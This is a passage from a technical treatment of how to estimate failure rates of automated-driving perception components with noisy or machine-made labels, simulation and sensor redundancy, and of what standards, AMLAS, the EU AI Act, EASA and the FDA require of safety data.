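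The general accuracy of the labels can be used to get s only if the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the component's. The correction fails when the component and the labelling model share blind spots, as in the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians. The component missed 200 pedestrians and the labels left out 100, of whom the component missed 90. The labels therefore cover 99% of the pedestrians but reveal only 110 of the component's 200 misses, or 55%.

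| | Unrelated misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| True miss rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Measured miss rate | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate, assuming s = 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Bound of Kläs and colleagues | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The correction gives the true rate if the component's misses are unrelated to the labellers', but barely more than half the true rate if they share misses. The bound is 50% above the true rate in the first case and nearly exact in the second. A developer can use the correction safely only after measuring s for the component under test, and needs to measure it again for each new version, which may share more or fewer of the labellers' mistakes.

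### Finding the better of two components

A theorem in *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) seems to contradict the concern about label accuracy. It applies to a developer who can afford a fixed number of noisy yes-or-no labels and wants to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Developers usually collect several labels per case and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, the developer is more likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one label each for more cases. For smaller budgets, they calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and a single label per case was consistently best.

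Only cases on which the two classifiers disagree affect their ranking. If each label is right with probability q, random label errors multiply the better classifier's average lead by 2q − 1. Labelling each case three times and taking the majority vote increases that lead by a factor of at most 1.5. Spreading the same number of labels over three times as many cases reduces the random scatter by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it ranks the classifiers more reliably than voting does.

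But ranking two components requires only the difference between their error rates. Suppose component A is wrong in 1% of cases and component B in 2%, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The measured error rates will be about 5.9% for A and 6.8% for B. The order is right, and a larger test makes it more certain. A larger test also makes the 5.9% more precise, but no closer to A's true error rate of 1%. To calculate the true rate, the developer has to know the label error rate very precisely. If it could be anywhere between 4.5% and 5.5%, A's true error rate could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.5%.

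The best way to use the labels therefore differs between the two purposes. The next table assumes 30,000 labels, each wrong 5% of the time at random, and a component that makes no mistakes. The ranking column uses the formula for random errors from the training calculations, n(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate after voting. The last column adds e to the 95% upper bound on the measured failure rate, as Kläs and colleagues do.

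| Labels per case | Cases | Wrong after voting | Worth for ranking, in accurate labels | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 5% | 24,300 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.73% | 9,700 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.12% | 5,970 | 0.33% |
| 7 | 4,285 | 0.02% | 4,280 | 0.13% |
| 9 | 3,333 | 0.003% | 3,330 | 0.09% |

Using one label per case is by far the best choice for ranking but by far the worst for the upper bound. If the developer knew the 5% exactly, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the 10.2% to about 0.2%, but an error of 0.2 percentage points in the assumed 5% would shift the result by about another 0.2 percentage points. The table also overstates the benefit of voting, because it assumes that labellers make mistakes independently.

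Dorner and Hardt make an exception when a classifier's exact error rate matters more than its ranking against others. Another exception applies when unlabelled cases are expensive, as recordings of dangerous moments are.

The ranking can also be wrong if label errors favour the worse component. Suppose only the better component is right in 3% of cases and only the worse one in 2%. If the labels are right 70% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second, the better component's measured lead is (0.7 − 0.3) × 3% − (0.9 − 0.1) × 2%, or −0.4%, so the worse component ranks first. A larger test would make this wrong ranking more likely. This could happen if the worse component learned from the model that labelled the test. If the label errors were independent, a majority vote of five labels per case would put the better component narrowly ahead again, but asking the same labelling model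 five times would change nothing.

The mapping experiments also show that a test with badly inflated scores can still rank methods in largely the right order. Dividing the data by location cut MapTRv2's score on nuScenes by 46.5 points, yet the order of the mapping methods stayed largely the same. The original division was less reliable for judging smaller design decisions. Training the network to also estimate depth had clearly helped on that division, but *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found no significant gain after dividing the data by location.

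A developer can therefore use many cheap labels to choose between versions of a braking component, provided that no version shares the labellers' mistakes more than the others do. The chosen version then needs a separate test with accurate labels to support a claim about its failure rate. Scores from the first test can't support that claim, even if the labels were perfect, because the chosen version may have scored best partly by luck.

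## Combining a small accurate test with a large cheap one

An accurate test can be smaller if the developer combines it with a large cheap one. The developer measures many cases with the cheap method and a few cases of the same kind with both methods. The few cases show how far off the cheap method is on average, and the developer corrects the large test's result by that amount.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 recordings of people crossing in front of test cars and wants to know how often the perception component detected the person too late to brake. Machine-made labels show late detections in 2.8% of the recordings. This is probably too low, because the labelling model, like the perception component, may at first overlook a half-hidden pedestrian. For another 2,000 recordings, chosen at random from the same drives, the developer pays for expert labels in addition to the machine-made ones.

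| Recordings | Labels | Late detections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Machine-made | 2,800 | 2.8% |
| 2,000 | Machine-made | 60 | 3.0% |
| The same 2,000 | Expert | 100 | 5.0% |

On the 2,000 recordings, the machine-made labels understate the share of late detections by 2.0 percentage points. Adding this to 2.8% gives a corrected estimate of 4.8%. If the 60 late detections are all among the experts' 100, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.6 points. The expert labels alone give 5.0% ± 1.0 points, and narrowing that to ±0.6 would take about 4,700 expert-labelled recordings.

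### Prediction-powered inference

This calculation is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Survey statisticians have long used a similar estimator. If f is the cheap measurement and Y the accurate one, then

estimate = (average of f over the N cheap cases) − (average of f − Y over the n accurate cases)

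The estimate is unbiased even if f is badly wrong. To see why, rearrange it:

estimate = (average of Y over n) + (average of f over N) − (average of f over n)

The first term is the ordinary result of the accurate test. The other two measure the same thing on two random samples from the same conditions, so they cancel on average, whatever errors f contains.

Errors in f do affect the precision. The variance of the estimate is Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N, and with many cheap cases the first term dominates. If f is a poor guide to Y, the interval can be wider than the one from the accurate labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying f by a weight chosen from the data. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the accurate labels.

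The benefit depends on the correlation r between the cheap and accurate measurements. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show that when cheap cases are plentiful, the share of accurate labels saved is about r². In the example, r is about 0.77, so the saving is nearly 60%. A negative correlation also helps, because the weight can be negative.

This method needs only the net effect of hidden failures and false alarms, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction needs a separate figure for each. With either method, the developer has to repeat the measurements for each new version of the component.

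The labelling model must also not have been trained on the expert-labelled cases, or its errors there will look too small. If a developer needs those labels for training, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use them both to train the model and to measure its errors, without permanently setting some aside. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many accurate labels to collect, and warns that a developer who treats predictions as accurate labels when planning will collect too few.

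### Sim2Val

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), mostly at NVIDIA, apply the same idea to simulators in *Sim2Val*. Their method needs two sets of runs:

- n paired runs, each with a real measurement F and a simulated measurement G of the same situation
- k unpaired runs, which exist only in the simulator

The estimate is the average of F − βG over the paired runs plus the average of βG over the unpaired ones, where β is the weight. Statisticians call G a control variate, a quantity that varies together with the one of interest and can therefore cancel some of its random variation. With the best β, the variance is

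(1 − (k/(k + n)) r²) × Var(F)/n

The last part, Var(F)/n, is the variance from the real runs alone. If r is 0.9 and there are five unpaired runs for every paired one, the factor in front is 1 − (5/6) × 0.81, or about 0.33, so the test is as precise as one with about three times as many real runs and no simulation. With a perfect correlation, it would be as precise as n + k real runs.

Luo and colleagues also derive the best way to divide a budget between real and simulated runs. The table applies their formula to a budget of $10,000, where each real run costs $100 and each simulated run costs $1.

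| Correlation r | Paired runs | Unpaired simulated runs | Worth in real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | None; 100 real runs only | None | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 450 | 119 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 800 | 163 |
| 0.9 | 83 | 1,630 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 4,070 | 1,730 |

Most of the money goes to real runs unless the correlation is very high.

If r is low, the developer can train a small network to predict the real measurement from the simulated one and from features of the scene, then use the prediction in place of G. The pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate, so this helps only if the correlation rises enough to make up for losing them. The developer can also train the network on pairs from other kinds of scene, which doesn't reduce the number left for the estimate.

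### Results for cars and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues tested the direct method, without the extra network, in three settings. The table gives one result from each.

| | Real intersections | nuPlan, near long vehicles | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly measurement | Real drive | Closed-loop simulation | Real walk |
| Cheap measurement | Simulation reconstructed from the recording | Open-loop test | Simulated walk |
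| Quantity | Distance to the nearest vehicle | Average position error | Error in following a speed command |
| Paired runs | 138 | 350 | 200 |
| Unpaired cheap runs | 781 | 1,669 | 400 |
| Correlation r | 0.995 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Costly runs needed without the cheap ones | 807 | 715 | About 201 |

The intersection result is close to the maximum of 919, the total number of real and simulated runs. The variance fell by 70% to 82% for the other real-road measurements, which included the distance from the centre of the lane and drives on curvy roads.

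The simulator replayed two seconds of each recording and then let the driving software control the car for eight seconds. Both versions of a scene therefore started with the same road, traffic and software. Much of the correlation probably comes from this shared start, because a truck that is close by in the real scene is also close by in the simulated one. A high correlation in average distance doesn't show that the simulator would reproduce a rare mistake.

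The nuPlan experiment used closed-loop simulation as the small, accurate test and involved no new real driving. The direct method needed 51% fewer paired runs. With the learned function, r rose to 0.83 and the reported saving to 58%, or 303 pairs instead of 715. But the formula for this figure counts only the pairs used in the estimate. In a related test with 715 pairs, 143 of which were used to train the network, the learned function did worse than the direct method until there were many more unpaired runs.

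The share of intersection scenes with less than a second to a possible collision is a measurement closer to safety, but its open-loop and closed-loop results had a weaker correlation of 0.43. At that correlation, even unlimited open-loop tests would reduce the number of closed-loop runs needed by less than a fifth.

For the robot, the direct method reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that also received the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, perhaps mostly because the command itself helps predict the error. They write that the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests.

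Their table doesn't support this. The variance fell from 2.048 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.926 × 10⁻⁵ at best. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so this improvement is equivalent to running about 6% more tests, or 213 instead of 200. The 38% probably comes from their formula, which requires 145 pairs at the higher correlation, since 200 is 38% more than 145. Including the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, five fewer than 200.

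### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, use "judge" for any cheap source of scores, such as a language model that marks another model's answers. They prove that if a test has yes-or-no results and the judge is no more accurate than the system it scores, no unbiased method that labels a random sample can save more than half of the accurate labels otherwise needed, however many cheap scores it uses.

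Dorner and colleagues first prove that the tuned form of prediction-powered inference is the best possible method in this setting, so the saving can't exceed r². They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system.

To see where the half comes from, suppose a component fails in 200 of 10,000 cases and the judge is also wrong in 200.

| Real failures the judge finds | False alarms | Judge's measured failure rate | Largest saving in accurate labels |
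|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 4% | 49% |
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | None |

Even in the best case, half of the reported failures are false. In the second row, the judge's average is exactly right, but the developer can't know this without accurate labels, and the saving is even smaller. The judge in the last row calls every result correct, so it is right 98% of the time but useless for measuring failures. High agreement with experts therefore doesn't show that a judge will save labels.

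Using a weak judge without correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge gets 5% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and two components are right whenever the judge is. Component A is also right in four-fifths of the cases the judge gets wrong, and component B in two-fifths, so their true accuracies are 99% and 97%. Measured against the judge's answers, A scores 96% and B scores 98%, because A is right more often when the judge is wrong, and those correct answers are counted as errors.

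Dorner and colleagues tested the limit using language models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the possible gain was usually less than that from doubling the number of accurate labels, and often much less. With yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge instead gave a probability for each answer, the gain also slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge.

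A more accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the system's, the developer's accurate labels can be worth at most 2/ε times as many. In the opening example, the labelling model is wrong in 2% of cases and the component fails in 5%, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is a factor of five, while the actual gain was a factor of about 2.4.

The theorem's limit doesn't apply to the intersection result, where each real run was worth nearly six, because the test measured a distance rather than a pass or fail. The simulator only had to show larger distances in the scenes where the real distances were larger. It didn't have to do the car's task better than the car. If the developer measured collisions instead, the limit would apply. For a car that collides once in 10,000 runs, the simulator could save more than half of the real runs only if its collision predictions were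 wrong in fewer than one run in 10,000.

### Choosing which cases to label

In the methods described so far, experts label a random sample. Active testing instead selects the cases whose labels are likely to reduce the uncertainty most, then weights the results so that the selection doesn't bias the estimate.

Suppose the labelling model in the opening example was confident about 90% of the recordings and unsure about the rest. Its labels hide a late detection in 0.2% of the confident cases and 18% of the unsure ones. A random sample of 2,000 recordings would include only about 200 unsure cases, even though the unsure group contains nine-tenths of the hidden failures. The developer gets a more precise result by choosing 1,000 recordings from each group.

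| | Confident cases | Unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the large test | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Recordings that experts label | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hidden failures they find | 2 | 180 |
| Recordings that each label represents | 90 | 10 |
| Estimated hidden failures in the large test | 180 | 1,800 |

The total is 1,980 hidden failures in 100,000 recordings, or about 2.0%. Without the weights, the developer would have estimated 9.1%. The 95% interval for the share of late detections narrows from ±0.6 to about ±0.4 points, with no extra labels.

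More elaborate versions of active testing choose one case at a time. A model predicts how likely each cheap label is to be wrong, and the software gives doubtful cases a higher chance of selection. The model updates its predictions after each new expert label. Dividing each result by its chance of selection removes the bias from selecting doubtful cases more often.

Every case must have some chance of being selected for labelling. If the labelling model is confidently wrong about people in dark clothing, a developer who labels only low-confidence cases will never find those errors. If a case's chance of selection is very small, its weight is very large, so one unexpected error can dominate the estimate.

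Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a related method to estimate how often language models fail. They group answers by an automated judge's confidence and can assign more human labels to the uncertain groups. They also restrict the judge's error rates to ranges estimated from the human labels, which makes the estimate more stable. The average squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, and the gain was largest when labels were scarce. However, restricting the error rates can bias the estimate, which is harder to accept in a safety claim because it can make a failure rate look lower than it is.

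Grouping can sometimes get around the factor-of-two limit, because the judge may be more accurate than the system within some groups. The saving within a group still can't exceed r² for that group. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with leading models, adding a judge's scores to a grouped test rarely saved more than half the labels that grouping alone needed.

### Error rates from sensors that disagree

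Fleet vehicles record far more driving than anyone can label, but comparing their sensors' outputs provides a partial check on each sensor. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on proving the reliability of perception, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) describe how to estimate each sensor's error rates without reference labels.

The method works as follows:

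1. Choose an area that several sensors cover, such as the lane ahead.
2. At each moment, record which sensors report an object there. With a camera, radar and lidar, there are eight possible patterns, from "none" to "all three".
3. Count how often each pattern occurs in the fleet data.
4. Find the error rates that best explain these counts.

If three sensors make independent errors, the counts provide just enough information to estimate seven unknowns: how often an object is present, and each sensor's rates of missed objects and false alarms. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so the eighth share follows from the other seven. Estimating the seven unknowns uses all of this information, so the counts can't also be used to check whether the errors are independent.

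*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tested the method on real data from five sensors, with human labels and high-resolution lidar as the reference. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but were not exact. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues got close estimates on Waymo data with some settings but not others. A developer without reference labels would struggle to tell which settings to trust.

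### What common causes hide

Sensors often fail together, for example when heavy rain affects the camera and the lidar. Suppose 100,000 pedestrians appear in front of the fleet and each of three sensors misses 1% of them independently. A car accepts an object if at least two sensors detect it. Suppose also that all three sensors miss another 100 pedestrians because of the rain.

| | Independent errors only | With 100 pedestrians hidden by rain |
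|---|---|---|
| Estimated miss rate per sensor | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| True miss rate per sensor | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Predicted misses after the vote | 30 | 30 |
| Actual misses after the vote | 30 | 130 |

In the fleet data, the 100 hidden pedestrians look the same as an empty road, so recording more data doesn't reveal them. The estimate for each sensor is almost right, but the car misses more than four times as many pedestrians as predicted.

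Common causes also undermine the main reason for testing sensors separately, which is that it takes far fewer hours. Berk and colleagues consider a target of one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. Testing the whole system against that target would take at least 2 billion hours without a failure. If the system uses a two-out-of-three vote and the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor can make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours and the system will still meet the target, because two sensors rarely err in the same half-second. Roughly 1,000 hours of testing could show that a sensor meets this lower requirement.

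The next table uses their model of dependent errors to calculate how quickly this advantage disappears. The test hours follow the rule of three.

| Chance that another given sensor makes the same error | Errors allowed per sensor | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero (independent) | 1.5 per 1,000 hours | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 per million hours | 900,000 |
| 1% | 3.4 per 100 million hours | 90 million |
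| 100% | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion |

Berk and colleagues expect sensors that use different physical principles to be only weakly dependent, and point out that this would still reduce the testing considerably. At 1%, the requirement is 34 times easier to meet than for the whole system, but 90 million hours is still far too long for an ordinary test programme. The developer would also have to show that the chance is no higher than 1%, which takes reference labels from a source that doesn't fail under the same conditions and enough recordings in which at least one sensor failed.

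### Averages, mismatched samples and rare failures

Sim2Val estimates only averages, and two cars can keep the same average distance from other vehicles even if one occasionally passes within 20 cm. Prediction-powered inference can also estimate quantiles, such as the distance that a car falls below in 5% of its runs. Much rarer events can be estimated only if the accurate sample is large enough to contain them.

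All the corrections also assume that the accurate and cheap cases come from the same conditions, and that these match the conditions of use. If experts label only daytime recordings, the correction misses the errors in machine-made labels for night recordings. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect test data in interesting or dangerous situations. Weights can correct for this if the developer knows how much more often those situations occur in the test than on the road.

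Rare failures are the hardest to estimate this way. Suppose a component fails once in 10,000 recordings and the machine-made labels catch only half of the failures. In a million recordings, they catch about 50, a rate of 0.005%. Experts then label 2,000 recordings. There is a 90% chance that these include none of the failures the machine-made labels missed, in which case the correction is zero and the estimate stays at half the true rate. The usual formula then gives a confidence interval of about 0.0036% to 0.0064%, which excludes the true rate of 0.01%.

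The formula fails because it treats the machine-made labels as perfect when the small sample contains no errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on this approximation, but these can't supply the missing information about hidden failures. By the rule of three, finding no hidden failures in 2,000 recordings shows only that the hidden rate is below 0.15%, which is 30 times the measured rate. Adding the million machine-labelled recordings therefore hardly improves on using the expert labels alone. Experts would have to label 60,000 randomly chosen recordings and find no hidden failures to lower the bound to 0.005%.

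## What standards and safety cases ask of data

A developer who cannot collect 60,000 expert-labelled recordings still has to decide how much data is enough and what to do about the gaps. Standards give a procedure for deciding this but hardly any numbers. The main standard for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each developer therefore has to argue the case for its own system.

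### From a hazard to a data requirement

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to build such an argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from the safety requirements of the whole system to the finished component. The stages use and produce 34 documents, lettered A to HH. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, and these documents are the evidence behind their pedestrian-braking demonstrator.

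The table applies the method to a pedestrian missed at night. The requirements and the example of the child come from Hawkins and colleagues, and the measurements follow their general advice.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for someone crossing in the dark |
| Component requirement | At 50 metres from a crossing, the perception component identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
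| Requirement on the trained model | It detects people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, draws boxes no more than 10% larger than necessary, and does both in all the lighting it will meet in use |
| Data requirement | Recordings cover all times of day, including rural roads lit by headlights and streets lit by lamps; labels mark the part of the body nearest the road |
| Measurement | Developers count the labelled pedestrians in each kind of lighting, and experts recheck a random sample of labels |
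| Recorded shortfall | There are no recordings of a child crossing in front of a fast car; the developer explains why and justifies using the data anyway |

The hardest part is choosing the numbers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for stop signs. The developer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver, and divides this by the number of signs along those miles to get the tolerable probability of missing a single sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so engineers also work out how many detections the decision component needs and how early the car has to start braking. In the example, the resulting requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of one.

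Paterson and colleagues do not give the tolerable number of missed signs, so the 95% is only an illustration. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a component that always detects 19 of 20 signs and never detects the other meets the requirement, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20. The developer therefore also needs a limit on missed frames for each sign, and a test with many different signs.

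### What each framework looks for in a dataset

AMLAS names four properties a dataset needs. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm list nine from ISO/PAS 8800. The table matches the two lists by meaning, although the definitions overlap.

| What the developer has to show | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | Accuracy | Accuracy | Quality |
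| The data correspond to the real sensors and surroundings | Relevance | Correctness | Quality |
| The mix of cases matches the mix in use | Partly relevance | Representativeness | Quality |
| No information leaks between training and test data | A rule for handling test data | Independence | Quality |
| Storage and processing have not corrupted the data | Not listed | Integrity | Quality |
| The data are not out of date | Not listed | Temporality | Quality |
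| The data cover all the conditions of use | Completeness | Completeness | Availability |
| Each class has enough examples | Balance | Not listed | Availability |
| Others can trace and check the data | A log of decisions about the data | Traceability, verifiability | Records of both |

Balance and representativeness can conflict. A dataset with as many pedestrians at night as by day is balanced, but it does not represent a road where most people walk by day. This mismatch does little harm in training. For the final test, Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting realistic cases likely to make the component fail, and do not require the data to be balanced or complete. The developers must not see these cases beforehand, or they could fix individual failures without fixing the underlying weakness.

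To estimate the failure rate on the road, a developer also needs a second, representative test set or has to weight the difficult cases by how often they occur.

ISO/PAS 8800 also describes a lifecycle for datasets. Developers write requirements, design the dataset, build it, check it against the requirements, check that it suits its purpose, and maintain it. Abbaspour and colleagues explain how safety analysis can find gaps before recording starts. In one technique, engineers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each planned part of the dataset. For pedestrians at night, "no" might mean that nobody recorded unlit roads, and "wrong" might mean that labellers marked shadows as people. Another technique starts from an accident and works back to possible causes in the data.

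Abbaspour and colleagues also searched the documentation of public driving datasets for evidence of the nine properties. For KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. They found no evidence of independence for nuScenes or Waymo. Because they reviewed only documents, these gaps do not show that the data are bad, but they do mean that a carmaker could not simply adopt one of these datasets and cite its documentation in a safety case.

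### Example thresholds without a derivation

The April 2026 revision of Abbaspour and colleagues' framework contains three sample requirements with numbers:

- The real-world test set has at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets for one task have at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated.
- Labelled pedestrians are no more than 70% hidden.

The framework says reviewers should make sure the 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but it shows no calculation for any of the three figures. By the rule of three, 2,200 independent frames without a failure would support a claim that at most 0.14% of frames fail. Frames from the same clip would support only a much weaker claim.

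The checks are also easier to pass than they look. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 are annotated but passes if all are annotated, even if many annotations are wrong, so other checks have to catch those errors. The 70% limit has a more direct effect on safety. Someone stepping out from behind a van is more than 70% hidden at first, so a test that follows this limit cannot show how early the component detects that person.

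*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to the stop-sign detector. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain.

| Data requirement | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's own camera | Accepted a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
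| All signs are British | Removed images of signs that do not apply in Britain |
| Boxes contain the whole sign, even if something covers part of it | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| Every kind of sign has the same number of images | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out some speed-limit signs |
| Images cover every possible combination of conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

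None of these requirements has a threshold for label errors, and the example does not give the size of the checked sample. Removing German signs also does not add the signs that are used in Britain but not in Germany.

The last requirement is very ambitious. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obstruction and damage make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 kinds of sign, one image of each sign in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Fewer would be needed in practice because some combinations are impossible, but one image per combination would give almost no information about the failure rate for that combination. Showing that the rate is below 3% takes 100 images without a failure.

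Hawkins sets numerical requirements for the trained model, such as an average precision of at least 0.90. In the fog test, the model meets this requirement up to level 0.5 on an artificial haze scale. The developer still has to show that real fog on the roads where the car drives stays below that level, which requires real images of fog.

### Turning "inaccurate labels" into checks for a train

A more detailed treatment of label errors comes from rail. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start from a list of known weaknesses of AI and break each one down until someone can answer "met" or "not met". Their example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. For the weakness "inaccurate data labels", they arrive at five requirements:

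| Requirement | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling follows quality guidelines | Documentation of the process | The content of the guidelines |
| Labellers know the guidelines | A test for labellers | The pass mark |
| A person reviews more than x% of the labels | A report on the review | x |
| Label errors change the network's performance by no more than a set amount | A comparison of two trained networks | The amount |
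| Someone corrects or removes labels that software finds suspicious | Scores from confident learning | The score that counts as suspicious |

Labelling guidelines matter because, without them, one labeller might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. To measure the effect of labelling errors, developers train the same network once on accurate labels and once on labels with deliberate errors, then test both on accurate labels. This shows how much harm a given type of error does, provided the deliberate errors resemble real ones.

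Schnitzer and colleagues define x only as a number between 0 and 100 that the developer fixes in advance. They leave thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts because no single value suits every project. But a percentage is an awkward unit here, because the number of labels that reviewers need to check hardly depends on the size of a large dataset. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of labels are wrong, they have to check about 3,000 random labels and find no errors. That is 3% of a dataset with 100,000 labels, but only 0.03% of one with 10 million.

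The requirement also covers only how much of the data people review. A report that people reviewed x% of the data satisfies it, even if they found that one label in ten was wrong. A stronger requirement would limit the error rate, require a random sample and specify what happens if the sample fails. Reviewers should also not rely only on the labelling guide, which may be faulty. Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their measures are sufficient.

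### Law and official guidance

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes some of these properties legal requirements. Data for training, validating and testing high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include "to the best extent possible", and hardly any large dataset could have met its requirements.

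These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. National Law Review reported the new dates that month. Even then, Article 10 will not bind carmakers directly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws.

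EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has developed guidance on "learning assurance". It extends the usual development process for aircraft software with steps for managing data, training the model and verifying both independently. The March 2024 version covers systems that assist people and those that work in a team with them.

These steps are difficult to carry out. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report by outside contractors that does not represent the agency's position, tested methods for measuring whether data are complete and representative. The contractors identified more than 15 factors that affect these two properties, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. Experts had to interpret all the results. The methods suited images and tables of numbers, but gave no useful results for speech from air traffic control.

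The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays closer attention to where labels come from. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard (the FDA's term for the reference labels) and how uncertain it is. If doctors supplied the labels, the manufacturer should also explain how it combined their opinions and how much those opinions varied. To follow this guidance, a manufacturer using the chest X-ray labels described earlier would have to report that five radiologists disagreed on more than half of the images.

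The method used to combine experts' labels can change a result considerably. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled eye scans. When the researchers replaced a majority vote with labels that the same specialists had agreed on in discussion, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

None of these official texts sets a maximum label error rate.

### Justifying a shortfall or counting it

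AMLAS allows developers to use imperfect data if they record and justify the gap. This resembles the principle in British safety law that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers keep improving the data until the effort of improving it further would far outweigh the benefit.

This approach makes sense partly because nobody can record large numbers of children running in front of fast cars, and a rule that required it would only stop the project. Some gaps are also hard to quantify, as the EASA contractors found. The principle still applies after a system reaches its numerical target, so a developer who can correct a batch of labels with little effort still has to do it.

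Kläs and colleagues reply that, in their experience and that of practitioners they consulted, making the remaining errors small enough to ignore usually takes far more than a reasonable effort. A developer who makes only a reasonable effort therefore still has errors that affect the result, and the calculation has to include them.

In their stop-sign example, wrong labels on 0.1% of the 100,000 images lower the number of misses allowed from 148 to 63. A component that misses 100 signs therefore fails if the calculation includes the label errors, but passes if the developer only records and justifies the shortfall, even though the justification doesn't change how many signs the car will miss.

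When a claim contains a number, Kläs and colleagues have the better argument, but they work out the calculation only for label errors and for use outside the operational design domain. A developer can treat a missing group of cases in the same pessimistic way. For example, if they have no data on children crossing at night, and such crossings make up 0.05% of pedestrian encounters, they can assume that the component always fails in them and add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate.

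This calculation requires evidence of how often such crossings occur. Even with that evidence, a car could meet a 0.2% target without ever braking for a child at night, so the most serious cases need their own limits.

The two positions can be combined. Kläs and colleagues want a safety case to include both the argument that developers removed faults as far as reasonably practicable and the argument that the system meets its numerical target. Jöckel and colleagues apply this division to test data, where developers correct wrong labels as far as reasonably practicable and then count those that remain.

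### Limiting the use instead of collecting more data

A developer who lacks data can sometimes change the system so that it needs less. With runtime monitoring, software checks for doubtful results during the drive and makes the car slow down or hand over control when it finds them. The developer can also keep the car out of conditions in which nobody has tested it.

Kläs and colleagues include both in their calculation for the stop-sign detector, which is meant for German roads. The table shows the highest failure rate that the test may support, at 99.99% confidence. Each row adds one item to those above it.

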